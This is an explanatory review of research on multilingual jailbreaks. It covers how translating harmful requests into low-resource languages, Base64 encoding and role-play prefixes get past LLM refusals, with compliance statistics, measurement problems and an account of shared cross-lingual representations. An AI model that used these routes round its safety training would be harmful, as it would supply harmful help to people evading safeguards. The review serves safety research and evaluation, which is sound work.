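# Why capabilities generalise across languages further than safety fine-tuning does

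## Safety training that weakens when the language changes

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can converse in dozens of languages. Their developers also train them to refuse harmful requests, but mostly in English. In many other languages the models refuse less reliably, and a model that turns down a request in English may carry it out when it is translated. Speakers of those languages get less protection, and anyone with a free translation service can exploit the weakness. The gap is also puzzling, because the same network's abilities generalise across languages further than its refusals do.

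In an early example, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports ChatGPT's replies to the same question about hiding self-injury, asked in four languages. The replies were safe in English and Chinese but tended to be unsafe in Thai and Swahili. By contrast, a chatbot of this kind can correctly say how many days a week has in both English and Swahili, though this harmless question is only an illustration and wasn't part of the test. Trouble reading Swahili probably doesn't explain the unsafe replies, since only 0.32% of ChatGPT's replies to 315 harmful prompts in that language were irrelevant or garbled. Most of the Swahili replies (91.75%) were still safe, but 7.94% were unsafe, compared with 0.63% in English. Three years later, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues,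 2026) still found a prompt that drew a safe reply in English and harmful ones in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin.

Abilities also weaken across languages, so their contrast with safety training is one of degree. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) tested two small open models on the same mathematics problems in English and 11 other languages. Accuracy fell by as much as 20 percentage points for one model and 15 for the other. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reports scores of only 23–35% on a multiple-choice knowledge test in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba, where guessing among four options would give 25%, so a model that answers in Yoruba may well be wrong. The tendency to respond to a request at all survives the change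 of language better than refusal does. The three models in the same paper refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages with plentiful text and 43.9% in six with little, and in those six they refused only 9.8% of harmless requests.

### How a model learns to answer and to refuse

Developers start with pretraining, which adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The text includes many languages in very unequal amounts, and the model learns them together. Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge but no particular habit of refusing. *The Language Barrier* (2024), an early study of the safety gap, reports that before any further training, Meta's Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 77.4% of harmful prompts in languages with a lot of text and 80.4% in languages with little. The large difference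 between languages appeared only after safety training, which lowered the first figure far more than the second.

Next comes instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on example requests paired with good replies, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it with more questions. Safety fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. It often happens alongside instruction tuning and uses the same method, since a refusal is also a kind of reply.

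Safety fine-tuning can work from examples or from preferences. With examples, developers pair a harmful request with a suitable refusal and train the model to make that text more probable. With preferences, people compare two replies to the same request, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to give the better reply a higher score. For a request $x$, a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$, training minimises

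$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred reply pulls ahead. Developers then adjust the language model itself to produce high-scoring replies, less a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. That penalty protects the model's fluency, and it will matter again below.

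A language model is a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer represents the input as a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. With an open model, researchers can read these lists, compare them between languages, and alter them while the model runs.

"High-resource" and "low-resource" describe how much training text is available in a language, not how many people speak it. Bengali has about 285 million native speakers, but Deng and colleagues class it as low-resource because it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They call a language high-resource if its share is above 1% and medium-resource if it is between 0.1% and 1%. Other researchers use different thresholds, so the labels mean little unless the languages are named.

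### The first reports

Two groups measured the problem in October 2023. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from the existing AdvBench test into 12 languages, gave them to GPT-4 and translated the replies back. Human annotators labelled each reply as compliance, refusal or unclear. Deng and colleagues built a new test, MultiJail, from 315 English prompts, which native speakers translated into nine languages. They used GPT-4 to judge the replies, after checking its verdicts against people's in a pilot.

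Both groups tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so their results can be compared. The figures are harmful compliance rates, the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully, which many papers call the attack success rate. A language's safety gap is its harmful compliance rate minus the English rate.

| Language | Yong and colleagues, AdvBench (%) | Deng and colleagues, MultiJail (%) |
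|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Italian | 0.58 | 2.54 |
| Chinese | 2.69 | 3.49 |
| Arabic | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Thai | 10.38 | 5.08 |
| Bengali | 13.27 | 12.70 |
| Swahili | not tested | 6.35 |
| Javanese | not tested | 11.43 |
| Guarani | 15.96 | not tested |
| Hmong | 28.85 | not tested |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08 | not tested |
| Zulu | 53.08 | not tested |

In the languages both groups tested, their numbers are fairly close except for Thai, even though they used different prompts, translators and judges. The alarming rates come from languages that only one group tested. This affects how to read the best-known number in this literature, the 79% success rate in the abstract of Yong and colleagues. That rate counts a request as successful if GPT-4 complied in any one of Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, so it describes an attacker with four attempts, and the rate for each language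 alone was much lower.

Hmong and Guarani also show that poor comprehension can hide a model's weak tendency to refuse. About two thirds of GPT-4's replies in each language were unclear. Sometimes it only identified the language or translated the request into English, and in some low-resource languages it misread "script" in a request about hacking as a play. GPT-4 refused only 4.62% of the Hmong requests, so its modest compliance rate in that language was due more to confusion than to refusals.

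Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave unsafe responses about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones (14.92% against 4.34% for ChatGPT, and 10.16% against 3.60% for GPT-4). Individual languages didn't always follow this pattern. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 18.10% in Thai, a medium-resource language, but under 9% in Swahili and Javanese, which are low-resource. The choice of language made much less difference when the researchers put a well-known English jailbreak, a role-play instruction written to stop the model from refusing, in front of each prompt. ChatGPT's unsafe rate then rose to 72.06% in English and averaged 80.92% in the other languages.

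The gap persists in newer models, though its size varies widely with the model and the test. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), for instance, Llama-3.1-8B replied unsafely to none of 75 English prompts but to 35 of 375 prompts across five other languages.

### Mismatched generalisation

Both groups explained their 2023 results with an idea published that July in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed that safety training fails in two ways. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt puts the model's training to be helpful in conflict with its training to refuse, for example by demanding that the reply open with an enthusiastic yes. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of input than safety training does, so the model can understand and follow some inputs that are unlike anything it has learned to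 refuse, and it responds to them as if it had received no safety training.

Wei and colleagues' clearest example was Base64, a standard way of writing any text as a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 complied with 34% of 32 harmful prompts in Base64, against 3% in plain English. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3% in Base64, mostly because it could not read them. 91% of its replies were unclear. A more capable model can therefore be less safe on inputs that a weaker one cannot read. Wei and colleagues listed translation as another way to disguise a prompt but did not measure it separately. Yong and colleagues measured it and also retested Base64. By then Base64 worked on only 0.19% of their prompts. They suspected that OpenAI had added safeguards against it, and if so, those safeguards did not extend to Zulu.

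Safety training has covered a narrow range of languages. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) looked at 24 leading models whose developers had published a report on them. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and testing in several languages.

The term "mismatched generalisation" describes the pattern more than it explains it. Instruction tuning is also a form of fine-tuning and uses far less data than pretraining, yet Wei and colleagues observed that it carried over to Base64 better than safety training did. The 2025 survey reports a similar difference across languages, where training a model to produce less toxic text transfers well but training it to refuse does not. Narrow coverage alone would not produce this difference, so an explanation also has to account for why refusal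 in particular transfers poorly.

### Three explanations

The most obvious explanation is unequal training data, at either of two stages. A model may have seen too little Yoruba in pretraining to understand Yoruba requests well, or it may understand them well enough but have seen too few Yoruba refusals during safety fine-tuning. Yong and colleagues attributed the safety gap between languages to the safety data. *The Language Barrier* attributes it to pretraining, because safety data translated evenly into every language still did little for the low-resource ones. Under either explanation, the gap should widen as a language's share of the data falls, but the remedies differ. If the model lacks refusals, adding some in Yoruba should close the gap in Yoruba. If it lacks Yoruba text, the added refusals should achieve little until it has learned more Yoruba, and its answers to harmless Yoruba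 requests should also be poor.

On the shallow-training account, safety training has a weakness that is present in any language. It may change the model too little, because the training objective itself includes the drift penalty described above, which Wei and colleagues point out penalises departures from the original model. Or the change may be tied too closely to the wording and format of the training examples; *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes safety training as prone to this kind of overfitting. If so, refusals should also fail in English when a request takes an unfamiliar form, as they did with Base64. A language with plenty of text should also do badly if safety training left it out. GPT-4's 0.58% in Italian seems to count against that last prediction, but outsiders do not know how much Italian OpenAI's safety data contained.

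The geometry account explains the weakening by where a request's activation lies. Subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones gives the refusal direction, and how far a new request lies along it is that request's harm score. A model tends to refuse when the score is high. On this account, the model's activations distinguish a harmful request in Yoruba from a harmless one, but the harmful request lies in a region where the mechanism that produces refusals fails to respond. *LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch of this sort, between an understanding of meaning that languages share and safety training biased towards high-resource languages. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) traces the path inside a model from the point where harm registers to the point where a refusal forms, for English and the major Indian languages.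 The failure could occur anywhere along that path. If this account is right, activations should still separate harmful requests from harmless ones in languages where the model complies with both, and pushing an activation along the refusal direction should restore refusals without new training.

Suppose a model answers harmful requests in Yoruba. If its activations for harmful and harmless Yoruba requests can't be separated, it has probably not learned enough Yoruba to tell them apart, and shifting the activations cannot produce selective refusal. If they separate cleanly, a lack of understanding is not enough to explain the failure. Neither result would settle whether the safety training was shallow. Holding the language fixed and varying the form of the request would test that better.

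The explanations can also be true together. Scarce Yoruba text could give Yoruba requests weaker or displaced activations, and a light round of safety training, mostly on English, could leave a refusal mechanism that responds only to activations much like the English ones. Evidence of displacement would then not count against a data shortage, because the shortage may have caused the displacement. In their strong forms, the accounts disagree about whether the model has usable information about harm in Yoruba and whether new Yoruba refusals would work without more Yoruba text.

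Some models are least safe in English, which none of the three explanations, as stated, would lead one to expect. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models, each a model with particular sampling settings, and 22 had their highest harmful compliance rate in English. Most of the 22 were versions of Grok, xAI's model family. Checking for replies that were safe only because the model hadn't understood the request changed the Grok rates by less than one percentage point.

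## How large the gap is and how it is measured

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, October 2026) covers the most languages of any recent test. Migone put harmful requests to ten widely deployed models in English and in 78 low-resource languages, and looked only at requests that a model had answered safely in English. On average, the models answered between 21.9% and 44.4% of these unsafely in translation. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues collected 1.9 million replies in ten languages and found that English had the highest harmful compliance rate overall, as well as in the 22 of 61 configurations mentioned earlier.

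The two results can both be right. The studies differ in their languages, models and judges, but some of the disagreement is pure arithmetic.

### A measure that cannot fall below zero

Suppose a model receives the same 100 harmful requests in English and in another language. It answers 20 unsafely in each language, including 10 that it answers unsafely in both.

| | Safe in the other language | Unsafe in the other language | Total |
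|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Unsafe in English | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The harmful compliance rates are equal, so the safety gap is zero. Migone's kind of measure uses only the 80 requests in the first row and gives 10/80, or 12.5%. It excludes the ten requests that led to harmful compliance only in English. Swapping the languages would also give 12.5%, but as a failure rate for English.

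In general, let $e$ be the share of requests answered unsafely in English, $l$ the share answered unsafely in the other language, and $b$ the share answered unsafely in both. Then

$$\text{safety gap} = l - e, \qquad \text{conditional failure rate} = \frac{l-b}{1-e}.$$

Since $b$ can't exceed $e$, the conditional rate is never smaller than the gap, and it can't be negative. A model that is much safer in Swahili than in English still has a positive conditional rate if it fails in Swahili on even one request that it handled safely in English.

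Chance also inflates the conditional failure rate. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same request may be refused on one run and answered on the next. A model that had a 20% probability of answering any request unsafely, in every language, would have a conditional failure rate of about 20% despite having no gap, and a second run in English would give the same rate. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which 18–28% of prompts got different decisions when only the random seed or the sampling settings changed. A conditional rate is therefore hard to interpret without a repeat run in English for comparison.

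Agreement figures have a similar problem. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) reports that safety verdicts agreed across 12 Indic languages in only 12.8% of cases. If agreement means that all twelve verdicts match, modest noise is enough to produce a figure that low. For example, if the verdict in each language independently matched the usual one 85% of the time, all twelve would agree on about 14% of prompts.

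The conditional rate is a good measure of the risk from someone whose request fails in English and who then tries a translator. That person doesn't care how often English would have worked, and a lucky second attempt is as useful to them as a real weakness. The rate is a much weaker measure of how well a model protects people who speak the other language.

*The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (Welo Data, 2025) appears to be an earlier account of the same data, and it reports the gap as plain differences in percentage points. It describes ten models, the same number of languages, prompts from five public test sets, machine translation, an automatic grader and more than 210,000 replies. Welo Data, which sells multilingual evaluations, lists Migone as its vice-president of research (Welo Data, 2026). Unsafe rates rose by 20–25 points from English to the low-resource languages in the worst-affected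 group of models, by about 15 in the next and by 6–9 in a third. A fourth group changed by less than 6 points because it was already unsafe in every language. These gaps are still large, but they sound less dramatic than 21.9% to 44.4%.

Rankings of models are even less reliable. Migone applied three conditioning schemes to the same replies, all estimating the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank between schemes. This can happen when each model is tested only on the requests it answered safely in English, because a cautious model's test then keeps nearly all the difficult requests, while a lax model's test loses them. Using only the requests that every model answered safely would give them all the same test, but an easier one.

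Welo Data's 2025 account reports that the odds of an unsafe reply were 60–90% higher in Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones, while word order made no meaningful difference. Migone also found the risk concentrated in certain language families, which ranked in much the same order across models, but warns that degenerate translations could account for this similarity. The differences between models in that ranking survived every control, so the study gives stronger evidence that models have different weak languages than it does about which families are weakest.

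Welo Data also runs a public leaderboard, on which all nine models were less safe outside English. The company chose 50 prompts to make the gap between English and low-resource languages as wide as possible, and gave priority to the languages with the largest gaps, so its results can't be used to estimate the typical gap.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

A raw harmful compliance rate combines the effects of the model's robustness, how hard the prompts are to refuse, and the language. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these using item response theory, which exam boards use to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. In this case, models take the place of pupils, and safe answers count as correct.

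They ran every MultiJail prompt ten times on each configuration. GPT-5.2 graded the replies from 5 (a clear refusal) to 1 (step-by-step help), with 0 for invalid replies. Scores of 4 and 5 counted as safe. The probability that model $j$ answers prompt $i$ safely in language $L$ is then

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\big]\Big).$$

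- $\theta_j$ is the model's general robustness, and $\delta_{jL}$ is how much more or less robust that model is in language $L$ than in English.
- $\beta_i$ is how hard the prompt is to answer safely in English.
- $\gamma_L$ is the extra difficulty that the language brings for every model and every prompt.
- $\tau_{iL}$ is what remains: the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language.
- $\alpha_i$ is how sharply the prompt separates robust models from weak ones.

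As before, $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The three language terms are zero in English by definition. For example, a model of robustness 0.9, close to the average, has about a 92% chance of replying safely in English to a prompt of difficulty 0 with a typical $\alpha$ of 2.7. Adding a $\tau$ of 0.46, the median size in the data, lowers that chance to about 77%.

If every Swahili prompt were one unit harder, the data alone could not determine whether that unit belongs in $\gamma$ or in all the $\tau$s. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages, held their $\tau$ values close to zero and measured the rest against them. In tests on simulated data, this worked well when some prompts were harder in translation and others easier, but it did worse than picking 40 prompts at random when half were harder and none easier. If nearly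 every request is harder to refuse in some language, the method could assign part of the effect to the wrong term.

With that reservation, the results show differences between prompts that averages hide. After allowing for the language-wide effect, 44% of the remaining 275 prompts were harder to answer safely in Javanese than in English, and 34% in Swahili, against 17–27% in the other seven languages. The largest values of $\tau$ were more common in requests about physical things, such as theft and weapons, than in requests about discrimination. Replies in low-resource languages also varied more from run to run, so a single run per prompt is least reliable in those languages, where the gap matters most.

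The model predicts well. Zhang and colleagues measured this by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen safe reply gets a higher predicted probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one, where 0.5 is guessing. The full model reached 0.94 on randomly withheld data and 0.875 on a language it had never seen. The $\tau$ terms contributed nothing to the result for the unseen language, since nobody can know in advance which prompts will be unusually hard in it. For an unseen family of language models, the full model did worse (0.834) than looking up how other language models did on the same prompt in the same language (0.863).

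### When English is the least safe language

Zhang and colleagues ran 16 models at up to four sampling settings each, so the 22 configurations in which English was the least safe language include some models more than once. The 22 consist of all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. With one setting per model, English was the least safe language for six of the 16 models.

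The result comes largely from Grok. Across all its configurations, harmful compliance was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. In the versions that answer without reasoning first, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. In the item response model, these versions have a robustness of −0.36, against an average of 0.92 for all configurations, and they do slightly better outside English. The difference seems better described as poor safety in English than as good safety in Bengali. GPT models followed the expected pattern and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

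Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the reversal occurs because the MultiJail prompts were originally written in English and work better in that language. Every model family received the same prompts, and only some showed the reversal. The researchers also repeated the test with XSafety, another set of harmful prompts. Again 22 configurations were least safe in English, this time out of 53, but eight Grok configurations had dropped out of the group and eight GPT configurations had joined it. The existence of reversals therefore replicated better than the list of models that show them.

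Results for open models are just as mixed. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), translation raised the attack success rate on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, from 0% to 13.7% for Olmo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Both versions of the Swiss model Apertus also did worse in nearly every language other than English, while Llama was most vulnerable in English. Yet in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Llama-3.1-8B was safest in English. Whether a model is safer in English may therefore depend on the prompts as well as the model.

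This explains much of the difference between the two big studies. Seventy-eight of Migone's 79 languages are low-resource. By Deng and colleagues' thresholds, only three of Zhang and colleagues' ten are, and the ten include Chinese, Italian and Korean. Zhang and colleagues' rates are also low outside Grok, averaging 2.3–4.4% over all ten languages for Claude configurations, 4.2–6.6% for GPT and 3.5–11.8% for Gemini. The conditional rates would still have been positive if every one of Migone's models had been less safe in English than in Zulu.

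### Misunderstanding, mistranslation and disagreeing judges

Confusion can make a model look safer than it is, as it did with GPT-4 in Hmong. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in Grok, the only model family that showed signs of confusion, by having GPT-4.1-mini separate genuine replies from failures to understand the language. Failures made up about 4% of the Javanese replies and 2.2% of replies across Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. Excluding them raised harmful compliance in Javanese from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below the 22.3% for English. The check catches only obvious confusion, because its instructions counted every refusal as genuine. It would have missed cases where the model half understood a request and refused out of caution.

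A "safe" label doesn't always mean that the model refused, and this problem is bigger for weaker models. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* found that the copyright items in its test measured capability instead of safety, because a model that can't produce a song's lyrics in Yoruba can't infringe their copyright. The problem also affects strong models. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) studied models that fetch a web page before they answer a harmful request. Closed models refused in 49.1% of answers when the page was in English and 43.2% when it was translated, and 9.0% of the answers to translated pages mentioned difficulties with the language.

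Translation quality seems to matter little, at least on average. In 2023, Deng and colleagues got unsafe replies to 11.15% of machine-translated prompts and 10.19% of human-translated ones. Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$. A few bad translations had a large effect, though. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of the MultiJail translations and found notable problems or worse in 11%, even though native speakers were supposed to have produced the translations.

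In the most extreme case, a question about hot-wiring a car without setting off the alarm was translated into Bengali as a question about warming up a car. GPT-5.2 still judged more than half of the replies unsafe. Other translations turned "drugs" into "medicine", and a question about drugging someone's drink into one about drinking it. Some faithful translations also seemed less harmful than the originals, for example when they mentioned the FBI or a US Social Security number. GPT-5.2 also rated 45 of the 315 English originals as benign or mostly harmless on their face, including one on how to stop criminals from using the asker's credit card.

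The AI judge adds its own error. Two of the paper's authors checked 300 replies and agreed with GPT-5.2 on whether a reply was safe in 93.2% and 96.6% of cases. That agreement is good overall, but 30 replies per language are too few to assess it well in any one language, and the checkers relied on Google Translate for languages other than English, Chinese, Thai and Bengali. In a larger comparison of three AI judges, the judges disagreed most often in Javanese, on 16.0% of replies, compared with 9.5% in English. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge raised GPT-4o-mini's harmful compliance rate from 6.6% to 9.7%, a difference at least as large as many of the safety gaps in the literature.

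### How useful the harmful answers are

A reply can comply with a harmful request and still be useless. Yong and colleagues concluded in 2023 that GPT-4 was "sufficiently" capable of producing harmful content in low-resource languages. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* disputed claims of this kind, including their reported 43% success rate for Scots Gaelic. It argues that many tests contain vague or unanswerable questions and grade poor replies as more dangerous than they are. Several jailbreaks also substantially lowered GPT-4's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects, so a jailbreak that gets the model to answer may also make the answer worse.

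Other work suggests the same. *The Language Barrier* found that GPT-4's replies to harmful requests in low-resource languages were more often harmful but also less often relevant. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) used a StrongREJECT score to grade replies to requests in nine languages besides English and reported that, with translation alone, harmfulness was "not high to begin with". *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) gives the clearest count. It tested requests in unusual scripts, such as Arabic typed in Latin letters. Of 12,000 replies, 548 engaged with the harmful topic but only 116 contained specific harmful content, so counting all 548 as harmful would have overstated the harm nearly fivefold.

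Two things have to happen for a request to produce usable harm:

$$P(\text{usable harm}) = P(\text{complies}) \times P(\text{usable} \mid \text{complies}).$$

As text in a language gets scarcer, models tend to comply with more harmful requests, but their answers tend to be less useful. The language with the weakest refusals is therefore not necessarily the most dangerous one. For example, a model that complies with 20% of harmful requests in one language and gives usable help in half of those cases helps with 10% of requests. A model that complies with 60% in another language but gives usable help in a tenth of those cases helps with only 6%, and so does less damage.

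Usability is the right standard for judging instructions on making a weapon, but a poor one for judging replies to someone thinking about self-harm, since a clumsy reply that encourages them can do harm without any expertise.

### Results for leading models

The best models show little gap on direct requests in widely used languages. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored models from 0 to 1 for safety on 670 prompts in each of four languages, including English.

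| Model | English | All four languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The second column includes the English prompts, so it understates the gap between English and the other languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash drops by 0.12 in the table, but its average over the three other languages is about 0.49, which is 0.16 below English. Scores at the top of the table are 1.00 in every language, so these prompts can't detect a gap there, though harder prompts or lower-resource languages might.

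*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested scarcer languages and found low but less consistent rates of harmful replies. Marx and Dunaiski sent translated MultiJail prompts to seven somewhat older commercial models in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu and labelled the replies by hand. Only DeepSeek-V3 exceeded 10% harmful replies, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Language predicted whether a reply was harmful, harmless or irrelevant, but its effect was not significant when harmless and irrelevant replies were combined (p = 0.089). They conclude that translation alone no longer gets past the safeguards. That may be too strong, because only 47 prompts had translations good enough to use, and English had the lowest harmful rate for every model.

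*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a joint exercise by government AI institutes, also found that safeguards tended to be only slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks and strongest for intellectual property. Where human reviewers disagreed with an AI judge, the human rating was used.

### Why a refusal rate is not an exam score

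Refusals of harmful requests fell by 44 percentage points between high- and low-resource languages in the three models that Aziz and colleagues tested, while accuracy in mathematics fell by at most 20 points in the two that Al Sahili and colleagues tested. The size of each drop depends on the test questions, so these figures don't show that refusal transfers less than half as well as mathematics. A question about how many days a week has would show almost no loss of ability in Swahili, while a competition problem might show a large one. Similarly, a model may refuse a blatant request in every language but a veiled one only in English.

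The same drop in percentage points can also reflect very different changes in difficulty. In the item response model with $\alpha$ at 1, one extra unit of difficulty lowers a success rate of 50% to 27%, but lowers one of 99% only to 97%. A behaviour near its threshold will therefore seem more fragile than one well above it, even if the change of language adds the same difficulty to both.

Exams also have right answers, whereas a model can get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything. A refusal score therefore measures judgement only if it subtracts refusals of harmless requests. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that some models refused harmless prompts in low-resource scripts while others let unsafe content through, and these errors could cancel out in a single pooled score. English is not always the right baseline for ability, either. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for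 Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that English-only tests may understate what a model can retrieve when the relevant knowledge exists mainly in other languages.

A sounder comparison would pair each harmful request with a harmless one that needs similar knowledge, and measure how much of its English performance on each the model keeps in another language. The most direct evidence is a specific, usable answer in Zulu to a request that the same model reliably refuses in English. Such an answer shows that the ability transferred without the refusal, and it doesn't require converting between capability and safety scales.

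## How pretraining produces representations shared across languages

A model that writes a usable answer in Zulu cannot have learned everything in that answer from Zulu text, because too little Zulu text exists. Much of the knowledge has to come from English and other languages with plenty of text, and the model needs some way to use it to answer a question in Zulu. Researchers who have studied the internals of these networks have a fairly good idea of how this works and when it fails.

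### From words to meaning and back

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The first layers mostly do work specific to the input language, such as joining the pieces back into words. In the middle layers, activations depend more on what the text means than on which language it is in, so a sentence and its translation produce similar activations. The last layers convert the result into words in the output language.

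Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, observed these stages in Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese. A model normally predicts the next token after its last layer. It multiplies the final activation $h$ by a matrix $U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities:

$$p = \text{softmax}(Uh).$$

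Activations have the same length in every layer, so the researchers could apply this step at an earlier layer to see which word the model would have chosen if it had stopped there. This technique is called the logit lens.

"Do Llamas Work in English?" tested Llama 2 on prompts with one obvious next word, such as a request to translate the French *fleur* into Chinese. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the first 40 gave almost no hint of the answer. Uncertainty about the next token was around 14 bits, compared with 15 for a blind guess among all 32,000 tokens. Between layers 41 and 70, it fell to one or two bits, and the most likely word was the English version of the answer ("flower"), although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word became the most likely only in the last ten layers.

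In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) measured how closely the activations for 5,260 English sentences pointed in the same direction as those for their professional Chinese translations. Because raw similarities are hard to interpret, they subtracted the average similarity of sentences that did not match. Translations stood out most clearly in the middle layers. Wu and colleagues call this shared region a semantic hub, after a theory that one area of the human brain combines information about a concept from the different senses. Sums showed a similar pattern, with the activations for "5+3" close to those for "five plus three".

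To check whether a model uses activations that are similar across languages, researchers change them and observe the output. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a test on the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The test used features, which are patterns of activity that each stand for something recognisable. Researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each time, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active and led to a concept of largeness, which the model expressed in the language of the question. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. Anthropic warns that the method captures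 only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, ran a larger test of this kind on EuroLLM, an open model trained mainly on European languages. They averaged its activations from translating a word such as "mill" between many pairs of languages. They then asked it to translate the Estonian for "skirt" into French and inserted the averaged activations partway through its computation. If the model then writes *moulin*, the French for "mill", those activations carry the concept without specifying the language. For most pairs of languages, this worked at least as well as asking the model to translate "mill". However, some of the apparent improvement reflected a change in behaviour rather than better translation ability, because the inserted activations stopped the model from copying words that are spelled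 the same in both languages but differ in meaning.

### Why predicting text rewards sharing

Pretraining rewards only better predictions, but sharing representations across languages helps with this because every language uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Suppose a model has learned from English that people put on a coat when it's cold. If a Swahili sentence about cold weather produces similar activations in the middle layers, the model can predict the Swahili word for "coat" without learning the connection again. Improving the shared part helps every language that uses it, while learning the same connection separately for each language would use up weights that could do something else.

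Models can learn representations shared across languages without translated documents or a shared vocabulary. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) compared models trained with and without translated documents. The translations sped up sharing early in training but made little difference by the end, and the paper suggests that limited capacity is a more likely cause. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) cites several studies in which cross-lingual transfer still occurred when researchers reduced or removed the overlap between two languages' tokens.

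Languages also describe much the same world, which alone makes their representations somewhat similar. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models each trained on a single language. Their activations for matching sentences grew steadily more alike as the training text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. Similar representations are not necessarily shared, however, just as two maps of a city can have the same layout but different grid references, so that an instruction written for one does not work on the other.

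A model also needs enough layers to develop shared representations. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained small models on five languages and measured how evenly each feature responded to them (*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, 2025). In 12-layer models, features were most multilingual in the middle layers and more language-specific at both ends, whether English made up 90% of the text or 20%. A 4-layer model did not show this pattern. Sharing seems to keep increasing in much larger models, since Anthropic found that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

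Models begin to share representations across languages early in training. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) followed a 1.7-billion-parameter model through early pretraining and found that it learned to translate words in two main phases, the first dominated by copying. Körner and colleagues examined 26 training snapshots of EuroLLM and likewise found that it copied before it translated. They also found that a shared set of concepts appeared early and then improved.

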